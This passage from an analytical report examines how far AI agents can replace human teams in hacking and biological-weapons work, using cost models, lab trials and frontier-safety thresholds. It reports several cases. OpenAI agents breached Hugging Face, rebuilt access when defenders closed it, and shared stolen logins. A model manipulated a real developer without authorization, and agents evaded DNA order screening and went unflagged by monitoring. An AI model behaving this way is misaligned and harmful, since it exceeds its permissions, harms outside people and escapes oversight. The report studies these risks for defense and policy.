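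Unlike AISI's ranges, Hugging Face had defenders who responded. According to *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed a path. This shows more persistence than the simulated networks could measure. But the defenders discovered the intrusion and removed the agents within days, so the breach is not an example of long-term stealth.

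OpenAI's own monitoring did worse. On June 27, a tool raised an alert about the agents' earlier activity, but staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach at Hugging Face until July 20, a week after it had ended.

The agents also worked together in a way OpenAI had not planned, turning a shared service for software packages into a message board where they exchanged passwords, tools and results. One agent posted login details it had found for 14 users, and agents in separate tests repeated a technique that another had discovered. They developed rules to keep their actions from conflicting. Within days they had accumulated something like a human team's shared knowledge, written down for others.

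An attacker with a comparable model could have caused the same breach on purpose, and would probably have aimed for something more valuable than test answers. It is less certain how soon a small group could do this, because OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model, which ran without the safeguards on its public products.

### Jobs that remain untested

None of these cases tested an agent's ability to recruit and manage a human source, such as the mole who helped with Stuxnet, but there is some evidence about simpler manipulation. In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 test attempts with seven models, some of which had access to the open internet. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer during the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained,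 unauthorized action against real people and organizations. An agent that attempts this without instructions could presumably do more with instructions, but deceiving a stranger online is much easier than keeping an employee's cooperation for months.

An attack on an isolated site would also still require people to go there. Agents might plan the visit or deceive an employee into making it. Either way, the group would depend on a person who could refuse, make a mistake or report the plan to the police.

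Testing an attack on industrial equipment is another job that agents have not taken over. Cooling Tower simulates such equipment, so success there shows that a model can reach and operate simulated controls, but not that an attack would have the intended effect on real machines. Stuxnet's developers needed a replica to check that.

Long-term stealth may be the most important omission for espionage. AISI's attempts lasted hours or days, and its ranges did not penalize models for being detected. A separate exercise, in which AISI used agents to look for flaws in a copy of its own systems, had mixed results. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A careless organization might therefore miss an agent that makes no effort to hide, but a spy must also evade better monitoring for months or years.

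### The same labor on defense

Defenders can also use agents to find flaws, and they can give an agent the source code and full access to their systems, which an attacker usually lacks. In AISI's exercise on its own systems, every model found something worth fixing. Anthropic gave organizations that maintain critical software early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model.

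But defenders must also fix the flaws they find. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. If agents report 1,000 flaws a month and the people who maintain the software can check and fix only 200, faster searching will not make anyone safer. Agents can also write fixes, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Google system, CodeMender, that does so automatically. Somebody must then install each fix on every affected computer, and until that happens, the fix helps attackers who use a system like exploit_agent.

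Hugging Face also found that safeguards can hinder defenders. It used AI to detect the July breach, but commercial models refused to analyze the records because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that defenders and attackers alike can run on their own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days.

Mathematical proof could reduce the need for fixes, because it can rule out a whole class of flaws before attackers look for them. The work has traditionally been too slow for most software. Proving that the core of one operating system, seL4, was correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing flaws it found. Anthropic writes in *LLMs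 are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that the guarantees are narrower than "secure". One proof, for example, rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size. Such a proof does not protect against a stolen password or an employee who downloads malware during a fake job interview.

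## Laboratory work that AI has and has not replaced

Biological laboratory work includes analyzing data, running specialized software, planning experiments, working out why they failed, handling materials at the bench, and coordinating all of this over months. An AI agent can do the computer work and plan experiments, but unless it controls suitable machines, it can only advise the people who carry them out.

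### Computer work

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in April 2026, describes a case in which an agent did most of a computational specialist's job. Some developers of biological AI models, which are trained on biological data rather than ordinary text, limit what the models can do before releasing them, to make misuse harder. Black, a specialist, had earlier spent several weeks showing that users could partly undo one of these safeguards. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, reproduced the finding in a weekend for about $760 using Claude Code, which did the hard parts and never refused.

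Comparing several weeks with a weekend is not quite fair, because Lukosiute could use code that other researchers published after Black's work. There was no comparison group, and one of the two measured improvements was not statistically significant. Lukosiute also knew how to build AI systems, so the case shows an agent replacing knowledge of biology more clearly than knowledge of software. Righetti and colleagues think the result itself adds little risk, because better models for the same purpose were already public.

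Computational teams in biology can be small even without agents. Three graduate students built one leading open model in four months, or one person-year of work. The data may be much harder to replace than the programmers, and may therefore be the main constraint on building a dangerous model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train, while the data it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect.

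AI helps novices much more with computer tasks than with physical ones. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological computer tasks as novices with only the internet. No comparable improvement has appeared in physical laboratory work.

### Planning and troubleshooting

Experts could already get useful advice from AI in 2025. In a case study in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers gave the model their experimental data, and within minutes it produced explanations they had missed despite long experience in the field. It also proposed several experiments, which the researchers still had to perform.

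Planning without an expert is less reliable. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a routine laboratory procedure for assembling DNA. GPT-6 Astra passed between 19 and 31 percent of attempts, depending on how much computation it used. Each plan cost about $2 at most, so a user could request many. If attempts were independent, three at the 31 percent pass rate would give a 67 percent chance of at least one good plan. But the user would still need an expert, or an experiment for each plan, to identify the good one.

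Knowledge tests are a poor guide to how well a model can do laboratory work. A 2025 study cited in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found that models that answered questions well in a scientific field were not reliably competent at lab work in that field.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice helps untrained people do laboratory work. The 153 participants worked in four-hour sessions at a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

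The researchers set five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Participants worked alone with a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and 76 to a comparison group. The comparison group could search the internet, read papers and watch videos, but could not use AI or ask anyone for help. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

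The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent).

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
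| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better. All the intervals include 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for the main measure is so wide that it is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

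The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner than the internet group. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63 percent of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so it could more easily be due to chance. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet group.

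After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all of the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes the doubling that Amodei reported from Anthropic's own measurements but not the tripling, although Anthropic may have measured different work.

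The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use. People with AI ordered materials for the DNA task sooner, but were no quicker to order the right ones. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that novices do not notice errors in AI-written instructions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. But over half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, so some skills that experts consider tacit may be easier to learn than the experts think.

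The trial was too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### Advice to novices is not a replacement for a team

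The trial tested mid-2025 models as advisers to untrained people. Participants had to carry out the models' suggestions themselves, and no model operated an instrument. A technician with ten years of experience might succeed with the same advice, and a model connected to a robot would not need a participant to do the physical work. The trial therefore does not show how many members of a skilled team an agent could replace.

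The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the stages. A small group would have to manage all of this, but it could use better models than those of 2025 and practice for longer than 156 hours. The trial's results could therefore overestimate or underestimate what such a group could do in late 2026.

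### Automated laboratories

Robots can supply some of the manual skill that the novices lacked. Laboratory robots are older than AI agents, but experts usually had to program each experiment. In 2025 and 2026, several teams connected language models to the robots.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published one of the largest experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find a cheaper way to make a standard fluorescent protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, Ginkgo's robots in Boston ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds in six months, the protein cost $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

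The project produced nearly 150,000 measurements. At one minute of manual work each, they would have taken a person 2,500 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work. Software rejected any of GPT-5's designs that the robots could not run, and only two of the 480 sample plates that went ahead had fundamental design flaws.

People still did a great deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the materials, and removed them afterward. When early results varied too much, staff tested the liquids by hand and changed some of them. They later improved two of the main ingredients. The paper has 52 authors, 46 of them from Ginkgo. Some probably worked on it only briefly, so the number does not measure the labor required, but it does suggest that the AI was far from working alone.

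It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The biggest improvement came after the team gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper by the previous record holder, Michael Jewett, but the team also improved the ingredients at about the same time. Jewett called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own, although GPT-5 had suggested one of his most important savings before it saw his paper.

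AutoDNA, a laboratory system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives agents more of the work. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described the system, and Nature published the research in November 2026. The user asks for an experiment in ordinary language. Separate agents then search the literature, choose materials, plan the work and write the code that controls the instruments.

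In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back correctly. This took 11,382 machine operations over 203.5 hours, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report. People mainly removed waste and refilled supplies when the system prompted them. Having one technician present throughout would take about 25 eight-hour shifts, although the technicians would spend much of that time waiting.

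Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes a system Google is building in which agents design molecules, test them with robots and use the results to improve the next designs. In one series of experiments, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but a further check showed that it was not. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round, according to 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, in China's Science and Technology Daily.

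| System | What the AI did | What people did while it ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots | designed experiments and interpreted results | wrote robot instructions, prepared and loaded materials, solved problems with the liquids |
| AutoDNA | planned the work, wrote control code and scheduled instruments | removed waste and refilled supplies |
| Google's prototype | designed molecules, planned tests and revised its designs | reviewed designs, checked plans and supervised the robots |

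The table leaves out the people who built these laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), a paper on Google's system, credits people who developed the controller, connected the instruments, and designed and ran the biological tests. James Zou of Stanford, quoted by 网易科技, warns that without standard connections between agents and instruments, every such laboratory could become a custom engineering project. Unlike a hacking program, a laboratory cannot simply be copied, because each new one needs its own machines and people to install them.

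Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratory machines that run day and night but still need people to fix them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that an agent's mistakes are more serious in a laboratory than in a document, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. AutoDNA reduces this risk by running the code in a simulation first. In one case, the simulation caught an instruction to measure a sample before the sample was in the instrument.

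These systems are good at repeating measurable operations on equipment chosen for them. They are much weaker evidence about work that changes from day to day or needs a machine the laboratory does not have. Smith and colleagues also write that most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory comes from materials rather than staff. Cheaper labor therefore saves little in such a laboratory.

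### Contract laboratories and screening

A small group that cannot build an automated laboratory could try to pay an outside laboratory to run its experiments. Contract laboratories have long done this work with their own technicians, and cloud laboratories let customers order experiments that robots carry out. The customer does not need to employ the laboratory's staff but must still know what to order and how to interpret the results, and an agent could help with both.

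A laboratory's owner can still refuse the work. Customer screening checks who is asking and whether they have a legitimate reason, while order screening checks what they want made. Righetti and colleagues argue that screening DNA orders and supervising cloud laboratories matter more now that agents can get around digital safeguards, and they recommend making DNA screening mandatory.

Order screening will not stop every dangerous request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents beat the median human expert on test tasks that included evading order screening. Customer screening is a useful second barrier because it does not depend on recognizing the order as dangerous. The technical validation in the OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment had a different purpose from either kind of screening. It made sure that the robots could carry out GPT-5's designs, and an experiment that nobody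 should run could still pass that kind of check.

### Coordination over months

Researchers have tested coordination less than any other part of laboratory work. AutoDNA's agents kept track of instruments and materials for eight and a half days. The OpenAI and Ginkgo project lasted six months, but people decided when to change the ingredients, which new materials to buy and when to give GPT-5 better tools. In Lukosiute's weekend project, a restart erased the agent's memory of its earlier work, and the new copy repeated a mistake that the first had already corrected. Lukosiute had told the agent to keep notes for its successors, but the notes did not prevent this.

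Better records, like those the agents kept in the Hugging Face breach, should solve much of that problem. A laboratory project also needs someone to find suppliers, deal with late deliveries, decide whether a failed experiment is worth repeating and notice when a colleague's results become unreliable. An agent could do some of this by email. None of these experiments shows whether it could keep doing so for a year, or whether its notes would preserve a team's communal knowledge.

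### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of labor substitution would compare a small group using agents with the full team that the agents are supposed to replace. The trial by Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without AI, so it measured uplift rather than substitution.

The project should be harmless but long enough to need several specialties. Making a set amount of a fluorescent protein to a required purity would work, because the product is safe and easy to measure. Every team would have the same budget and deadline, and would order its own materials, set up its own equipment and combine the stages itself.

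| Team | People | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | ten professionals with all the necessary specialties | internet and ordinary software |
| Small group | three people without those specialties | internet and ordinary software |
| Small group with agents | three similar people | the same, plus AI agents |
| Small group with agents and robots | three similar people | the same, plus an automated laboratory |

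The researchers would record whether each team succeeded, how long it took and how many hours people spent on each kind of work. They would have to include the hours of anyone who maintained the robots or prepared materials for them. Otherwise, the researchers would credit the agents with work that people did.

A second set of teams could show which jobs agents can fill. An agent would replace the computational specialist on one team and the planner on another, and a robot would replace a technician on a third. Some teams could also replace half of their members midway through the project. If teams with agents recovered faster, this would be evidence that the agents had kept some of their teams' communal knowledge.

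If the task is too hard, almost everyone will fail, as in the 2025 trial. A pilot study with a few teams would help set the difficulty. If small teams succeeded 10 percent of the time without agents and 50 percent with them, about 25 teams of each kind would give a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many is feasible. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited over 7,000 people, ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts, and divided them among three groups with similar experience of AI.

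Professional teams would be much more expensive, since 25 of them would require 250 people for months. Researchers could start with a few, because professionals should succeed often enough to give a rough standard. Comparing the groups that have agents, with and without robots, would be the most informative for security. If they succeeded only with robots, control over automated laboratories would be a strong safeguard. If they did just as well without robots, three untrained people with good advice would be enough for the manual work, and safeguards would be needed elsewhere.

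## When a lower cost makes an attack possible for new groups

If three people with AI agents could match a team of ten professionals, a project would become cheaper as well as smaller, and the feasibility claim and the cost claim could both be true. Suppose agents cut the cost of an attack from $10 million to $2 million. An actor with $50 million could already afford the attack and would now save money, which fits the cost claim. An actor with $5 million could afford it for the first time, which fits the feasibility claim. An actor with $500,000 still couldn't afford it. A lower cost makes an attack possible for any actor whose budget lies between the new cost and the old one, if money was all the actor lacked.

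### The cost formula

How far the cost falls depends on how much of it was labor. Let *w* be the cost of one person-year of work and *L* the number of person-years, so that labor costs *wL*. *K* is the cost of everything else, such as materials, machines and buildings. Agents take over a share *s* of the labor, at a fraction *r* of what people would have cost. The old total is *wL* + *K*, and the new total is

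*C′* = *wL*(1 − *s* + *sr*) + *K*

Inside the brackets, 1 − *s* is the labor that people still do, and *sr* is the price of the agents' share.

Two hypothetical programs each cost $10 million. Agents replace 90 percent of the labor (*s* = 0.9) at 1 percent of its old cost (*r* = 0.01).

| | Mostly labor | Mostly equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Labor before agents | $9 million | $1 million |
| All other costs | $1 million | $9 million |
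| Labor that people still do | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Agents | $81,000 | $9,000 |
| New total | about $1.98 million | about $9.11 million |

Actors with between $1.98 million and $10 million can now afford the labor-heavy program. The equipment-heavy program is newly affordable only to actors with between $9.11 million and $10 million, and few groups are likely to have a budget in that range. A state that could always spend $10 million can now run the labor-heavy program five times for the same money.

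Once agents are this cheap, a further fall in their price hardly matters. If they were free, the labor-heavy program would still cost $1.9 million, only $81,000 less. If they could do 99 percent of the labor instead of 90, it would cost $1.18 million, about $800,000 less. After the first large fall in price, the share of the labor that agents can do therefore matters much more than the further falls that *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts. Better agents could not bring the program's cost below $1 million, because its materials and equipment cost that much.

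The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' results. If checking takes a tenth of the time people would have needed to do the work themselves, it adds $810,000 to the cost of the labor-heavy program, ten times the price of the agents, and brings the total to $2.79 million.

### What agents cost compared with people

Assuming that agents cost 1 percent as much as people would have put their cost far too low in 2025. ARTEMIS, an agent system that competed with professional security testers that year, cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, so *r* was about 0.98. At that price, replacing 90 percent of the labor cuts the labor bill by less than 2 percent. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview cost roughly $770 per success on The Last Ones, the British government's simulated company network, compared with $1,200 for a professional's time, so *r* was about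 0.64.

The 2026 campaign against 1,200 websites used about $5,000 worth of AI. The work would have taken people an estimated 1,350 to 27,600 hours, which at $60 an hour is $81,000 to $1.7 million. These figures give an *r* between 0.003 and 0.06, so 0.01 is a reasonable value for this kind of hacking. However, the three cases involved different work, and they differ partly because of the assumptions about how long people would take.

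### Hacking, biological and nuclear programs

Using the same values of *s* and *r* for every program shows how much depends on labor's share of the cost.

| Program | Labor as a share of the old cost | New cost as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking operation at RAND's fourth level (OC4) | nearly 100% | about 11% |
| Experiments in an automated laboratory | under 50% | over 55% |
| Manhattan Project | at most 32% | at least 71% |

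RAND's budget for an OC4 operation is $10 million, nearly all of it for 100 person-years of labor. Agents would cut the human labor to ten person-years and the budget to $1.09 million, just above the $1 million limit for OC3, the highest level a small group can reach.

But RAND's budget leaves out infrastructure that the attacker already has. A newcomer who had to spend another $5 million on it would need $6.09 million in total. Agents might reduce that extra spending too, because some of what attackers buy is other people's labor. If agents can find an exploitable flaw, for example, the attacker doesn't have to buy one, which replaces part of *K* with the lower cost of the agents' work.

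The figure for biology comes from the laboratory that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used, where most of the cost of experiments was for materials rather than staff. Labor would be a larger share of the budget in an ordinary laboratory, but more of it would be manual work that agents can't do, so *s* would be smaller. The Manhattan Project figure rests on the generous assumption that all research and operating costs were for labor that agents could largely replace. Construction costs are in *K*, even though they include labor, because agents can't do the physical work of building.

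### Groups that cannot buy labor

The formula assumes that anyone with enough money can hire the necessary staff. Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars but could not find a bacteriologist it trusted. For a group like that, no budget was large enough. If agents can do the missing specialist's job, they make the attack possible for such groups however rich they already were, so the range of newly sufficient budgets has no upper limit.

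Small groups may also need less cash than the formula gives, since their members may work without pay. At $100,000 per person-year, the labor-heavy program originally took 90 person-years. Agents would reduce that to nine, and if members did that work unpaid, the group would need only $1.08 million for the agents and everything else. But it would still need nine people to work full time for a year, with the skills the remaining work required.

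### Attacks that become worth their cost

Criminals compare an attack's cost with what they expect it to earn. If a professional hacker needs eight hours at $60 an hour to break into a small company and can expect to make $200 from it, the attack costs $480 and loses money. The campaign against websites cost $50 per break-in, and at that cost the same attack makes a profit. The hacker could already carry out the attack, so the lower cost adds victims without adding attackers, which is a form of the cost claim.

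Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects the lower cost of attacks to hurt small and medium-sized companies most, because attackers previously thought them too small to justify a tailored operation. Many of these companies have no security staff on duty at night. In a European survey that Koch cites, 57 percent of smaller businesses said a serious cybersecurity problem would probably put them out of business.

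Koch argues that most petty criminals will not become elite hackers but will be able to use services in which more skilled people have packaged the difficult work. They would not have to develop it themselves, just as the criminals who use Cairn did not have to write it. Koch's paper draws on other organizations' reports and does not test the idea, and its timetable already looks too slow. Koch expected packaged agents to let more attackers run multi-step campaigns in 18 to 36 months, but criminals were doing so within the year.

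### When every step has to work

The cost formula gives the price of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If every step is essential and failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, which is *pⁿ* for a project with *n* steps that each work with probability *p*.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all 20 steps work |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
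| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An agent that gets each step right nine times out of ten is much less useful for a long project than it sounds. If a project has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the agent's reliability on each step from 90 to 99 percent makes success almost seven times as likely.

One job that nobody can do well is enough to ruin a project. If 19 steps each work 99 percent of the time and the last works 5 percent of the time, the project succeeds about 4 percent of the time. If the group cannot do the last step at all, the project fails however well the agents do the other 19. South Africa's bomb designers were in this position in 1977, when they had a device but no enriched uranium for it. Agents that do 95 percent of the jobs might therefore save a state a great deal of money and still leave a small group unable to attack.

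Trying each step twice raises the chance of completing all 20 steps from 12 to 82 percent, because a step that works 90 percent of the time will work at least once in two tries 99 percent of the time. Hackers benefit most, because another attempt may cost them a few dollars and take a few hours, while a failed laboratory experiment may use up weeks and scarce materials. Retrying does not help if the group does not notice that a step has failed, as happened with Aum's supposed botulinum toxin, or if the agent fails for the same reason every time.

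Unreliable agents can make each success more expensive. Suppose the original staff of the labor-heavy program complete each step 99 percent of the time, while a group using agents does so 90 percent of the time. If failures show up only at the end, the original staff spend an average of $12.2 million per success ($10 million divided by 0.82). The group with agents spends $16.3 million ($1.98 million divided by 0.12), although each of its attempts costs a fifth as much.

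If each failure is obvious at once, the group can stop and save the rest of the money. If costs are also spread evenly over the steps, replacing the original staff with cheaper agents lowers the average cost per success from $11.1 million to $7.2 million. But a group with $2 million could still pay for a few attempts at most, and most of those would probably fail, while a state could keep trying until one worked.

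### From a test result to the risk of an epidemic

Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI uses a similar multiplication to turn test results into an estimate of the risk that an individual or very small group will cause an epidemic.

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make a suitable virus
- the effect of police and other obstacles that would stop some of them
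- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack would start an epidemic
- the number of people the epidemic would kill

Righetti made separate estimates for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. Righetti based the estimates on historical cases, interviews with experts, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare events.

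The main scenario assumes an AI that is a good coach for both laboratory work and planning. Righetti counts an AI as a good coach if it enables an additional 10 percent of science graduates in a randomized trial to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if an expert panel rates its attack plans as satisfactory.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make the virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
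| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Chance per year, reviewers' estimate | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' estimate | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The table's figures are middle values from simulations or surveys, so multiplying the middle values of the individual quantities doesn't exactly reproduce them.

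The number of able people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly able people are science graduates without a biology doctorate, who Righetti assumes are less likely to try. The estimate for people with biology doctorates is about 0.3 attempts per million people per year. The estimate for science graduates is 0.03, rising to 0.06 with AI. If all 981,000 able people were as likely to try as those with biology doctorates, the chance of an epidemic would be about 6 percent a year instead of 1 percent.

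These rates partly conflict with Amodei's view that people with doctorates have too much to lose. Righetti assumes that they are the most likely to attempt an attack, perhaps because they have more reason to expect success. How much the risk grows when AI gives the same ability to people without doctorates depends on which view is right, and laboratory tests of AI models can't settle that.

The results are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15 to 12.75 percent, a factor of 85. The reviewers came to similar middle values, but they reviewed the same report and used the same structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence. GovAI offers the model as an online calculator where others can enter their own assumptions.

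The trial of 153 novices produced no evidence that mid-2025 models had reached Righetti's threshold for laboratory coaching, but it was too small to rule out an important effect. In a further scenario, where AI also helps to discover dangerous viruses, the estimate rises to 50,000 expected deaths a year. None of these figures accounts for new safeguards.

In Righetti's scenarios, the AI is an adviser. An agent that ran the experiments itself, using robots, would affect the estimate differently, because the attacker would need less skill but would need access to the robots. Righetti's model could represent this by raising the share of people with enough skill and lowering the number with the necessary resources.

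### OpenAI's "net new" criterion

AI developers have had to decide how much additional danger justifies restricting a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a type of risk closely. These include a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

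The remaining condition is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it would be impossible to cause as described without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. The description includes the scale of the harm, who causes it and at what cost, so a lower cost alone can make a harm net new. If frontier AI cuts the cost of a severe attack from $10 million to $1.98 million, the attack is net new at a price of $2 million because nobody could previously have carried it out for that amount. This is true even if the only people who want to carry it out are officials of a state that could always have paid the full $10 million.

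The criterion does not specify how large the saving has to be. Taken literally, it covers even a fall from $10 million to $9.11 million, since nobody could have carried out the attack for $9.5 million before. The other conditions exclude many attacks that become cheaper. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance would not qualify, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Breaking into online shops for $50 each would not qualify either, unless the total damage amounted to a national disaster.

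Righetti calculates that an AI coach would cause about $100 billion in additional expected damage each year and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's definition describes the harm itself, whereas Righetti's figure averages many years with no epidemic and a rare year with millions of deaths. Such an epidemic would easily meet the definition. OpenAI requires a plausible route to such harm but does not set a minimum probability.

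### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds that OpenAI uses to judge models on each risk it tracks. A model at the High threshold significantly amplifies existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could introduce unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

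The distinction between the High and Critical thresholds differs from the one between the cost claim and the feasibility claim. A novice who makes a known biological weapon with AI is a new attacker using an existing pathway, so a model that enables this is at the High threshold, not the Critical one.

OpenAI defines its High threshold differently for weapons and hacking. A model reaches the threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give meaningful help to novices, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background. This is a version of the feasibility claim. A model reaches the hacking threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of important security flaws. A model could do this for criminals and states that are already capable, so the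 hacking threshold also covers the cost claim.

OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold comes close to describing a program without staff. In biology, a model reaches the threshold if it can carry out the entire production of a biological threat using connected equipment and no human intervention, or if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. In hacking, the model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

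OpenAI does not apply these thresholds to nuclear weapons. It lists nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, meaning that the risk does not yet meet the five conditions but needs further study. This is consistent with the cost of nuclear programs, most of which would remain even if agents replaced personnel. OpenAI does not give that reason, but it does mention the difficulty of handling classified information.

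### The first model rated Critical

OpenAI applied the Critical threshold to a model for the first time in 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model. By September 1, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

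The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking features.

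The rating is good evidence that agents can replace people in finding and exploiting flaws, one of the most expensive jobs in a hacking unit. But GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges that the security company Irregular set it, so the rating does not mean that the model can do every difficult task. OpenAI's definition also does not require that a small group be able to complete an attack.

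### Anthropic's and Google's thresholds

Anthropic and Google also have thresholds, which they have revised more recently than OpenAI has revised its own. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, on April 17, 2026. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 thresholds when it released Astra, although it had promised in August to change the framework. OpenAI is also working on a framework for the safety of training itself, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28.

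| Threshold | What the model must make possible | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | novices create known threats | new attackers |
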